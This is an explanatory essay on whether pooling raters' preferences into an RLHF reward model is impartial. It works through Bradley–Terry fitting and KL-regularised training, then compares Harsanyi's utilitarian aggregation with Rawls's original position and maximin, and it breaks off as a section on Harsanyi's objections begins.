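# Whose Impartiality Does a Reward Model Trained on Many Raters Implement?

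## How do many people's judgments become one reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good response but most people can say which of two they prefer. They pay or invite people, called raters, to compare responses. A second model, the reward model, learns from the raters' choices to give any response to any prompt a single score. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

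Raters often disagree, but standard practice is to pool their judgments, which means fitting one reward model to all of them together with no record of who made which. Pooling resolves every disagreement one way or another while treating all raters alike, so it looks impartial. Whether it is impartial depends partly on what impartiality means, which philosophers and economists disagree about, and partly on the details of how pooling works.

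RLHF is now only one part of post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Other stages teach the model the question-and-answer format, or train it on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. RLHF mostly shapes tone, style and the kind of helpfulness that no program can check. Two raters can disagree about these qualities without either being mistaken. Language models now supply some of the comparisons that only people used to make, but the arithmetic for pooling them is the same. Outsiders do not know how many comparisons come from models. Lambert writes that the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, although academic work finds synthetic ones about as good.

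### One prompt, two replies

Suppose a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Lambert gives two replies that a language model might produce after an early round of training on example answers. The blunt one tells the user to run through the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one says that this sounds stressful, suggests a single practice run, and says it's fine to rest.

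A rater reads the two and picks the warm one. This adds one row to the training data, containing the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. The row omits the rater's name and reasons, and usually the strength of the preference. Some interfaces ask how much better the chosen reply is, but developers commonly reduce the answer to chosen and rejected. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2's reward model, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Raters may also rank several replies at once. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the standard method, they ranked four to nine replies per prompt, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs.

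The developers repeat this over thousands of prompts and many raters. The rows for any one pair reflect a win probability, the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers one given response to the other. If 60 raters in 100 choose the warm reply, its estimated win probability against the blunt one is 60%. But few pairs get close to a hundred votes. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that each rater sees only a small subset of the responses and that only a few raters see each response. The developers therefore leave most win probabilities unmeasured and rely on the reward model to estimate them.

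### From choices to scores

To get from votes to scores, developers need an assumption that links them, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a predicted 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring response's chance is 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction. A score of 5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the formula doesn't make it a measure of how much anyone benefits.

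Fitting the reward model means looking for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each row, the training procedure charges a penalty, the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function and log the natural logarithm. In words, the penalty is small if the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one, and large if it scores below. Take the hundred votes on the panicking presenter and try a gap of 1 in favour of the warm reply. Each of the 60 votes for warmth costs 0.31 and each of the 40 votes for bluntness costs 1.31, an average of 0.71. A gap of 0.41 brings the average down to 0.67, and no other gap does better, because 0.41 is the gap that predicts a 60% win probability. For a pair taken in isolation, then, the fit reproduces the vote. The 40 dissenters do have an effect, for without them the best-fitting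 gap would grow without limit. They can narrow the gap but, being fewer, they cannot reverse it.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. It uses the same parameters to score every response to every prompt, so what it learns from one pair affects how it scores others. Judgments about the panicking presenter, for example, also affect how it scores responses to a nervous job applicant whom no rater considered. Dai and Fleisig compare this with an election, where voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model must also score responses nobody has judged. They distinguish two things that fitting the model does at once: generalising from judged responses to new ones, and aggregating the judgments of people who disagree. In 2024 they wrote that research on RLHF had looked almost exclusively at generalising.

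### From scores to behaviour

The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training adjusts those probabilities to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × (drift from the starting model).

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its old one, and β sets how much drift costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply. The policy that strikes the balance exactly gives each response a probability proportional to

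(starting probability) × exp(score / β).

Under this formula, a weaker penalty (a smaller β) can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the policy. Suppose the warm and blunt replies are the only two possible and start out equally likely, with the fitted gap of 0.41 between them. At β = 1, the trained policy gives the warm reply 60% of the time, which matches the vote. At β = 0.1, it gives the warm reply 98% of the time, even though the votes and the reward model are the same. For the same reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that aggregation errors that look minor in the scores can become large in the policy.

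Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. It scores a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the starting policy. It puts that score into the same logistic loss, so it pools the raters' judgments in the same way.

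### Where the disagreement goes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a single underlying score, the same for everyone, and treats all disagreement as random error by raters who misread, tire or waver. Raters are then interchangeable, as Halpern and colleagues put it. This assumption is often reasonable. If raters are asked which of two summaries leaves out the main point of an article, a lone dissenter has probably misread something, and more votes will outweigh the mistake. The survey acknowledges that the method has done well on tasks where raters largely agree.

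The panicking presenter is a harder case because very different groups of raters could produce the same sixty votes in a hundred for the warm reply. They could be a hundred hesitant people, each of whom would pick the warm reply six times in ten. They could be two camps, sixty people who always want comfort and forty who always find it cloying. Or eighty might have no preference and choose at random because the form requires an answer, while the other twenty prefer the warm reply. About half of the eighty would then pick the warm reply, adding forty votes to the twenty.

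Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish such populations. The data determine only the overall split, so more anonymous votes would only sharpen the estimate of 60%. When two populations produce the same split, no statistical test on such data can guarantee better than chance accuracy in identifying the real one. Asking the same rater the same question twice and letting raters decline to choose would help. For the three populations just described, the paper's formulas give these figures.

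| Population | Votes for the warm reply | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Declines to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hesitant | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Two camps | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly indifferent | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |

An anonymous dataset of forced choices contains only the first two columns of figures, which are identical in every row. Pooled data lack the last two columns. The remedy will probably work less well in practice than in theory. The proof treats a rater's second answer as a new, independent draw from the same fixed preferences, but people remember their first answer and may repeat it to be consistent, which would make a hesitant crowd look like one divided into camps. The paper also tests its estimators only on synthetic data. The negative result is more robust. It already assumes that indifferent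 raters are equally likely to choose either option, and Saravanan and colleagues note that a bias toward one option would muddle the data further.

A policy that nearly always gives the warm reply leaves hesitant raters little worse off, since each of them was close to indifferent. If the raters are instead split into camps, the same policy gives forty people in a hundred the reply they would have turned down every time.

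Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context when developers combine the data anonymously. The question the rater was answering can also be hidden context. For example, one public dataset from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, mixes comparisons in which raters judged helpfulness with others in which they judged harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the mixture has no input that identifies which quality the rater was judging.

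Siththaranjan and colleagues open with an invented example. A company builds an assistant to guide high-school students through college admissions and collects feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. Some of the comparisons concern information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, and most customers would rather read about something else. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, and the poorer students lose information they needed to see how they could afford college. If 80% of the customers are well-off and everyone votes along those lines, the fitted reward gap is 1.39 points against the grant. The gap would be the same whether the poorer students stood to lose a minute's reading or a degree. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that pooling judgments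 into one reward model settles conflicts between people with different stakes, even when the developers thought they were averaging out noise. Pooling is in effect a vote, and they show that the votes add up according to an old electoral rule, the Borda count.

### What "impartial" might mean

Whether a decision of that kind is impartial depends on whom the chooser is supposed to be impartial towards, and in what respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) treats impartiality in its broadest sense as a formal notion, on which a choice is impartial when some fact about the people concerned does not influence it. An impartial choice in this sense can still be wrong. A parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two sons will inherit an heirloom is impartial between them, but does wrong if he has already promised it to one of them.

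Impartiality in a reward model could mean that each judgment counts equally. The logistic loss meets this standard because every comparison enters the sum in the same way, and swapping two raters' names would not change any score. But this does not give each person equal weight. In a plain sum over comparisons, a rater who judges a thousand pairs is counted a thousand times, and a rater who judges one pair is counted once. Someone who uses the finished product but never rated anything is not counted at all. Developers also decide whom to recruit and what to tell raters to look for before the loss is calculated.

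Impartiality could also mean giving each person's welfare equal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view" of the universe. On this reading, it matters how much each person gains or loses, as well as whether they gain or lose. A row of preference data records which response a rater preferred, but not how much anyone would gain or lose, so counting judgments equally does not by itself weight welfare equally. The Pell Grant vote is a case where the two could differ.

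Impartiality could instead mean choosing what one can justify to each person the choice affects. Cottingham (1998), in *Impartiality*, traces to Kant a tradition that grounds impartiality in fairness and equal respect for persons. On this view, a greater total benefit is not enough to justify a choice. A student who never heard about the grant because the assistant left it out might reasonably reject the explanation that most customers preferred to read about something else, even if their small gains added up to more than her loss.

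The last two readings are associated with the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, respectively. Harsanyi expressed the equal weighting of people's welfare mathematically. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that alignment researchers who defend aggregating preferences commonly appeal to his work, and argues that they often misapply it. Rawls asked what principles people would agree to if none of them knew who they would turn out to be. Neither theory was developed for a logistic loss summed over anonymous rows, so we still need to ask which of these kinds of impartiality, if any, such a sum delivers.

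## What does Harsanyi's impartial observer do with people's preferences?

Harsanyi argued that anyone who judges impartially and rationally must rank options by the average of people's utilities. He gave one argument for this in 1953 and another in 1955, and was still defending and revising them in the 1990s. Both rely on measuring how strongly a person prefers one thing to another by looking at how they choose between gambles, a method John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s.

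Suppose Ann is the panicking presenter. She likes the warm reply best, the blunt reply second and no reply least. We give the warm reply a utility of 1 and no reply a utility of 0. To place the blunt reply on this scale, we find the gamble between the warm reply and no reply that she considers exactly as good as getting the blunt reply for certain. If that gamble has a 90% chance of the warm reply, the blunt reply has a utility of 0.9, and she barely minds bluntness. If it has a 40% chance, the utility is 0.4, and she minds bluntness a good deal. She would vote for the warm reply in both cases, so we can tell them apart only by her choices between gambles.

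A person whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. One of these conditions, called independence, holds that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. As with temperature scales, the zero and the unit of these utilities are arbitrary, but the ratios between differences are not. Many economists thought these utilities described only a taste for gambling. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*, Harsanyi wrote the 1953 paper, while still a student in Sydney, to refute the view that these utilities had no bearing on social welfare.

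### An equal chance of being anyone

The 1953 argument starts from what makes a judgment moral. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, describes a man who prefers capitalism because it has made him a millionaire, whereas socialism would make him a badly paid official. His preference may be reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgment. If he instead chose between the two systems assuming he had the same chance of occupying every social position in each, his real position would no longer sway his choice, and Harsanyi would count his preference as a moral one. The man may know his real position, but he must do his best to disregard it. An outsider could make the same judgment, and Harsanyi presents this chooser as a modern version of Adam Smith's impartial and sympathetic spectator.

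The arithmetic is short. If there are n people and option x gives person i the utility Uᵢ(x), an observer with a 1/n chance of being each of them has an expected utility of

(1/n) × [U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + Uₙ(x)].

This is the average utility of option x. A rational observer maximises expected utility, so picks the option with the highest average. The observer adds people's utilities, following the theory of rational choice under risk, and weights them equally because of the equal chance of being each person.

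Harsanyi's standard protects a minority only when its members have enough at stake. In the college-admissions example, 80% of the assistant's customers are well-off. Suppose each well-off student loses 1 unit of utility by reading about the Pell Grant, and each poorer student loses 10 by not hearing about it. The observer's expected loss is 0.8 units if the assistant mentions the grant and 2 units if it doesn't, so the observer wants it mentioned. If each poorer student stood to lose only 3 units, the expected loss from leaving the grant out would be 0.6 units, and the observer would side with the majority.

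Harsanyi asks the observer to imagine having each person's tastes, education, social background, values and psychological make-up, as well as their circumstances. Otherwise the observer would be averaging their own reactions to other people's lives, like someone who hates seafood judging a fish-lover's dinner by their own disgust. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call this requirement the principle of acceptance. They point out that Harsanyi's 1953 paper contains nothing like it, that it first appears in a footnote to his 1955 paper, and that he stated it precisely only in 1977.

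From acceptance, the observer learns how Ann ranks her own prospects and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not how her gains compare with anyone else's. Suppose Bob prefers the blunt reply and puts the warm one at 0.8 on a scale from no reply (0) to the blunt reply (1). If the assistant must give both of them the same kind of reply, Bob loses 0.2 of his scale when it is warm, and Ann, in the case where she minds bluntness, loses 0.6 of hers when it is blunt. The observer can't decide between the two replies without knowing how much of Ann's scale is worth one unit of Bob's. This amounts to having a preference between being Ann with a warm reply and being Bob with a blunt one.

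Harsanyi's answer was that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. In his dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he writes the comparison as a function V(A, R), where A is a person's position and R lists the psychological characteristics that make one person's tastes differ from another's. V is the same for everyone, so its values are on one scale. He admits that we know very little about V and will make significant errors, especially about people from very different backgrounds. The method also assumes that people respond in much the same way once we allow for their differences in taste and upbringing. He concedes that no observation can confirm this, but argues that we rely on the same assumption whenever we credit other people with feelings at all. He thought the method might still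 fail for some cultural tastes, because there may be no way to tell whether admirers of an esoteric kind of abstract art enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves.

### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 paper reaches a similar result without asking anyone to imagine being somebody else. This second argument, the aggregation theorem, has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory.
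- The moral preferences of whoever is judging on society's behalf satisfy them too.
- If everyone finds two gambles equally good, they are equally good morally, and if someone prefers one gamble and nobody prefers the other, the preferred gamble is morally better. This is the Pareto principle.

From these it follows that the moral value of an option is a weighted sum of people's utilities,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

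in which every weight is positive.

The premises don't mention adding, yet they lead to a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people, paraphrased here, shows where the sum comes from. Ann's and Bob's utilities each run from 0, for the worst outcome that person might face, to 1, for the best. W(a, b) is the moral value of an outcome that gives Ann utility a and Bob utility b, with W(0, 0) set at zero. The argument compares two gambles on a fair coin.

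| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann gets a, Bob gets b | Ann gets 0, Bob gets 0 |
| Opposite luck | Ann gets a, Bob gets 0 | Ann gets 0, Bob gets b |

Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both gambles, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is indifferent too, since he has an even chance of b or 0 in both. By the Pareto principle the gambles are equally good morally. Since moral preferences also follow expected utility, we can write

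½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b),

and because W(0, 0) is zero, W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). The value of the whole outcome has split into a part for Ann and a part for Bob.

It remains to show that each part is proportional to that person's utility. By the definition of her scale, Ann is indifferent between having utility a for certain and a gamble that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. Bob stays at 0 throughout, so he doesn't mind either. By the Pareto principle again, W(a, 0) equals a × W(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives b × W(0, 1). Therefore

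W(a, b) = W(1, 0) × a + W(0, 1) × b,

which is a weighted sum. The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi's own proof needed this too, though he didn't say so until 1992.

In the table, Ann and Bob do well or badly together under shared luck, while under opposite luck one of them always loses out. A critic who values equality in itself will prefer shared luck even though neither Ann nor Bob does, and so must reject the Pareto principle for gambles. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, acknowledges this concern for equality as a principled reason for rejecting it.

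The theorem does not determine the weights. Ann's weight is W(1, 0), the moral value of her having her best outcome while Bob has his worst, and the three premises allow it to be any positive number. Two judges can therefore satisfy all three premises and choose different replies. On the scales above, a judge who weights Ann and Bob equally prefers the warm reply, which scores 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 against 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for the blunt one. A judge who gives Bob four times Ann's weight prefers the blunt reply, which scores 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 against 1 + 3.2 = 4.2 for the warm one.

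Requiring equal weights doesn't settle which reply is better either, because the units of utility are arbitrary. If we measured Bob's utility from 0 to 4 rather than from 0 to 1, equal weights would favour the blunt reply. In 1977 Harsanyi added a symmetry axiom, which requires the moral ranking to treat everyone's utility alike, but it has a definite meaning only if the utilities are already on a common scale. For this reason, the economist John Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) describes Harsanyi's results as axioms for "weighted utilitarian" rules. Greaves, who otherwise defends Harsanyi, accepts this point.

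Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a rational and impartial judge must act as if making interpersonal comparisons, even without adequate evidence for them. That is right, but the comparisons we could infer from such a judge's decisions would be the judge's own and might be bad.

### Which preferences count

In his 1955 paper, Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences from their ethical preferences. In 1977 he called them personal and moral preferences. Subjective preferences guide everyday behaviour and are seldom entirely selfish, but most people care more about themselves, their families and their friends than about strangers. Ethical preferences are those a person has in the possibly rare moments when they force themselves to be impartial and give everyone's interests the same weight. In theory, two people who agreed on the facts and on how to compare utilities would have the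 same ethical preferences, even if their tastes were very different.

Harsanyi's formula combines everyone's subjective preferences into an ethical preference, so it matters which kind a procedure collects. Suppose Bob likes bluntness but, when asked which reply is better, picks the warm one because he believes most people want comfort. If the procedure records this as Bob's own preference, it counts the people who want comfort twice, through their own answers and his, and doesn't count Bob's taste at all.

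Harsanyi wanted to add up people's true preferences, the ones they would have with all the relevant information, careful reasoning and a clear head. He distinguished these from manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on mistakes or passing emotion. His 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. Harsanyi counts the preference for A that Ron would have if he knew the facts. The same paper sets aside spurious preferences, such as a taste that someone professes, and perhaps comes to believe in, because it is fashionable. Harsanyi still insisted that the final standard of what is good for Ron is Ron's own corrected preferences, not an expert's idea of a good life.

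In the 1977 essay Harsanyi went further and excluded antisocial preferences, among them sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are fully informed. His reason was that utilitarian obligations rest on goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. The exclusion doesn't follow from the equal-chance argument, because an observer who might turn out to be the sadist, with the sadist's tastes, has a reason to give those tastes some weight. It is a further moral judgment, and somebody has to decide which preferences it covers. Harsanyi offered no formal test for this. In a footnote he wrote that a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward for utilitarian philosophy.

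### Does a utility for gambles measure welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen raised the best-known objection to Harsanyi in the 1970s, and Weymark later developed it. Utilitarians want to maximise total or average welfare, but the utilities Harsanyi adds up come from choices between gambles, and those choices may depend on a person's attitude to risk.

Suppose Ann's welfare under the blunt reply is exactly halfway between her best and worst outcomes. If she is cautious, she might still insist on an 80% chance of the warm reply before giving up a certain blunt one. Her utility for the blunt reply is then 0.8, so her loss from bluntness enters the sum as 0.2 rather than 0.5.

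Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how much can depend on this. Suppose two people have 5 units of welfare each in one outcome, while in another one person has 10 and the other has none. Total welfare is the same, but if each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, total utility is 4.47 in the equal outcome and only 3.16 in the unequal one. Harsanyi's sum then follows prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. The theorem therefore ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk, and it yields utilitarianism only if people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare. They would then have to be indifferent between keeping their current welfare and taking an even chance of doubling it or losing it all, which few people find obviously right. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report Sen's verdict that the impartial-observer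 theorem is "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense".

Harsanyi replied that attitudes to risk need an explanation, which is usually how much people care about what they might win or lose. A man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 may want the money for a deposit on a car he badly needs, and hardly miss the $5. Someone who risks their life to escape a government that has barred them from university shows how much they value an education, and Harsanyi saw nothing wrong with giving such a desire a high social priority. Ng (1999) also defends him, arguing that the two kinds of utility are the same. Harsanyi's reply fits these examples better than it fits cautious Ann, who may be reluctant because she dislikes gambling itself.

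Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before decision theory, talk of "how much" better off someone was had no single precise meaning, much as "twice as big" could refer to a cube's side, face or volume. On her view, Harsanyi made a vague term precise and could then prove something about it, so he did not confuse welfare with something else. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers another defence, by the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that they identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not accept that it meets the normative challenge.

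This dispute affects how we describe the theorem's result but doesn't threaten its additive form. Risk-based utilities certainly reflect how much people care, but calling their sum a sum of welfare requires either a further argument or a stipulation like the one Greaves defends.

### Fairness and the coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond disputed a different premise in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine, there is only one dose, and each would gain 1 unit of utility from it. Giving the dose to either of them produces a total of 1. Tossing a coin produces an expected total of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1, which is also 1. By Harsanyi's formula, all three options are equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better than giving the dose to Ann outright, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

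Anyone who agrees with Diamond must deny that moral preferences satisfy independence. If it makes no moral difference whether Ann or Bob gets the dose, independence implies that a lottery between the two is no better than either. Harsanyi defended independence in general terms, saying that people deciding on society's common interests should meet standards of rationality at least as high as those they apply to their own affairs. But this defense works only if the same kind of standards apply in both cases. Someone choosing only for themselves has nobody else to treat fairly, whereas someone who gives Ann the dose without holding a lottery may give Bob grounds for complaint.

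Broome's reply keeps independence by describing the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw is different from being passed over, and if being passed over is worse for Bob, his utility should be lower in that outcome. The coin toss then has the higher total. This is probably Harsanyi's best answer, but it requires utilities to reflect how people were treated as well as what they received. It also won't satisfy those who think unfairness is bad even when it makes nobody's life worse.

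### When people hold different beliefs

Now suppose people disagree about the probabilities. Ann is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow, and Bob is 90% sure it won't. A bookmaker offers them a bet in which the winner gains 1 unit of utility and the loser loses 2. Ann expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 units, and so does Bob. Both want the bet, so by the Pareto principle it is better than no bet. But their total utility will fall by 1 whether or not it rains. A judge who weights them equally and maximises expected utility must therefore reject the bet, whatever the judge believes about the weather.

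Unequal weights could solve the problem for this bet, but the problem is general. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, explain that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend from risk, where everyone accepts the same probabilities, to uncertainty, where people may have their own. They describe three responses. The ex ante response respects people's preferences between uncertain prospects, including the beliefs behind them, but no longer requires society's ranking to follow expected utility. The ex post response keeps that requirement and respects people's preferences about final outcomes, but evaluates the prospects with a single set of probabilities. The third response is to compromise by weakening both requirements.

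The ex post response seems closest to the spirit of the impartial observer. Greaves mentions an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. Ann and Bob agree to the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather. Harsanyi's appeal to informed preferences also supports this response, since people with all the relevant facts would disagree less. But they could still disagree about the future, which no one has the facts about yet, and Harsanyi thought that different judgments about the future were the main source of moral and political disagreement among people of goodwill. Someone has to choose the probabilities, and the equal chance of being Ann or Bob doesn't determine them.

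### What Harsanyi's observer requires

A procedure for combining people's judgments would need the following in order to count as Harsanyi's observer:

1. The right people. The average must include everyone whose life the choice affects, whether or not they took part in the judging.
2. The right kind of preference. Each person's entry must be what they want for their own part, corrected for mistakes and without malice. It must not be their guess about what others want or their own verdict on what would be best for all.
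3. Comparable gains and losses. The procedure must register how much each person stands to gain or lose, in units that mean the same for everyone. It does not need to know who is better off overall, a comparison that matters much more to Rawls.
4. Equal weights. Once the gains and losses are on a common scale, a unit must count the same whoever receives it, however many judgments that person has supplied.

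## What would Rawls's contractors choose, and how did Harsanyi and Rawls answer each other?

Harsanyi's observer assumes an equal chance of being each person. In Rawls's original position, which is central to *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), people know neither who they will be nor the odds, and Rawls concluded that they would reject average utility. Harsanyi (1975) noted in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that he had used a similar device in 1953, four years before Rawls first did. Both men thought that not knowing one's own position makes a choice fair, but they disagreed about how a sensible person would then choose.

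### Behind the veil

The original position is an imaginary meeting where the parties must agree on principles for their society, and each tries to do as well as possible for the citizen they represent. A veil of ignorance hides that citizen's race, gender, income, wealth, natural talents and religious and political convictions from them, as *Conflicting demands on a modern healthcare service* summarises it. A party who can't tell whether her citizen is a Catholic or an atheist has no reason to favour either. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, describes the parties as trustees, who may not gamble with the basic rights of the people they act for.

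The parties know general facts about psychology and politics, but not the culture or history of their own society. They therefore can't estimate how likely their citizen is to be poor or to belong to a religious minority. Rawls lets them use a probability only if some established fact supports it. Harsanyi's observer would instead treat every position as equally likely. According to Harsanyi, Rawls accepted that this is the reasonable default for anyone who must use probabilities in complete ignorance, but objected to using them at all without evidence.

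The parties compare societies by primary goods, which citizens need whatever else they want from life. These include basic rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. The parties can't compare societies by how satisfied people would be, because they don't know what their citizens enjoy.

The parties choose principles for what Rawls calls the basic structure, meaning a society's main political and economic institutions and how they fit together. They don't decide individual cases, such as which patient a doctor should treat first. Philosophers disagree about which institutions belong to the basic structure. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some include only institutions that can legally coerce people, which excludes private companies, while others include institutions that profoundly affect people's lives. On the first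 view, Rawls's principles don't apply directly to a company's choice of reward model.

### Two principles in a fixed order

Rawls argued that the parties would agree on two principles, which he later worded roughly as follows:

1. Each person has an equal right to a fully adequate scheme of basic liberties that is compatible with the same scheme for everyone else.
2. Social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions. They must attach to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

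The first principle takes priority over the second. A society may limit a basic liberty to protect another, but never to increase total wealth or welfare. Within the second principle, fair opportunity comes before the condition about the least advantaged, which Rawls called the difference principle.

To see how the difference principle works, suppose a society has two groups of equal size and four possible economic systems. The figures show each group's share of income and wealth.

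| System | Less advantaged | More advantaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best for the less advantaged | 14 | 20 | 17 |
| Best on average | 12 | 30 | 21 |
| Best for the more advantaged | 8 | 32 | 20 |

Rawls has the parties start from equal division and ask which departures everyone could accept. Moving to the second system benefits both groups, perhaps because higher pay draws people into more productive work. Moving to the third raises the average, but the better-off gain at the others' expense. Under the difference principle, the parties agree to stop at the second system. A refined version, the lexical difference principle, breaks ties between systems that are equally good for the worst-off by comparing how the second-worst-off fare, and so on upwards.

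### Two rules called maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. The difference principle applies it to inequalities in primary goods, once liberties and opportunities are secure. Decision theorists use the same name for a rule of prudence, under which one person facing an uncertain future chooses the option with the best worst outcome. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called the two "very different things". They are easy to confuse because he had used the rule of prudence to argue for the principle of justice. Anyone who plans as if they will occupy the worst position in society will want that position to be as good as possible.

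Rawls thought the rule of prudence made sense only in unusual circumstances, and he named three conditions:

- The chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
- The best worst outcome is already satisfactory, so there is little reason to risk it for more.
- The other options have worst outcomes that are far below that level, and perhaps intolerable.

Rawls believed the original position meets the last two conditions to a high degree. The two principles guarantee everyone a decent position with full liberties, whereas average utility might permit a society to restrict a small minority's religion if the majority gained enough from it.

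In his 1974 paper, Rawls defended the difference principle without relying on the rule of prudence. He argued that people could more easily keep an agreement to it, even if they ended up badly off, and that it was clear enough for citizens to use in public. It also required less information, since finding out what helps the poorest group is easier than adding up everyone's gains and losses.

### A lottery on which the two rules disagree

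Suppose a society consists of Ann and Bob, and we can measure their utilities on one scale. An arrangement called Even gives each of them 9 units. Another, called Uneven, gives Ann 0 and Bob 25. You will be either Ann or Bob, but you don't know which.

With an equal chance of being Ann or Bob, you expect 9 from Even and ½ × 0 + ½ × 25 = 12.5 from Uneven, so Harsanyi's observer picks Uneven. Under maximin, you compare the worst outcomes, 9 and 0, and choose Even. You would do so even if Bob stood to gain 25,000. Someone maximising expected utility would choose Even only if they thought the chance of being Ann was above 64%.

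Contractors who don't know the odds don't have to use maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists maximin as one of four rules for choosing without known probabilities. Another is minimax regret, which picks the option that minimises the most you could miss out on. If you choose Even and turn out to be Bob, you miss out on 16 units, but if you choose Uneven and turn out to be Ann, you miss out on only 9, so minimax regret picks Uneven. Rawls needs his other two conditions to rule out minimax regret.

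Those conditions concern what the numbers stand for. If Ann's 0 means a dull job, risking it for 25 looks reasonable. If it means losing the freedom to practise her religion, a utilitarian could say that the 0 should have been −100. The average for Uneven is then −37.5, and both rules pick Even. This objection implies that Rawls's theory is utilitarian after all. He replies that anyone can present a theory of justice as maximising a "suitably doctored utility function". His would represent the needs of free and equal citizens, not people's actual preferences. The reply is fair, but it also shows that the dispute is partly about what utility should measure.

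### Harsanyi's objections

Harsanyi wrote his critique in May 1973. Rawls responded to parts of it in the 1974 paper, and Harsanyi answered him in a postscript when the critique appeared in 1975.

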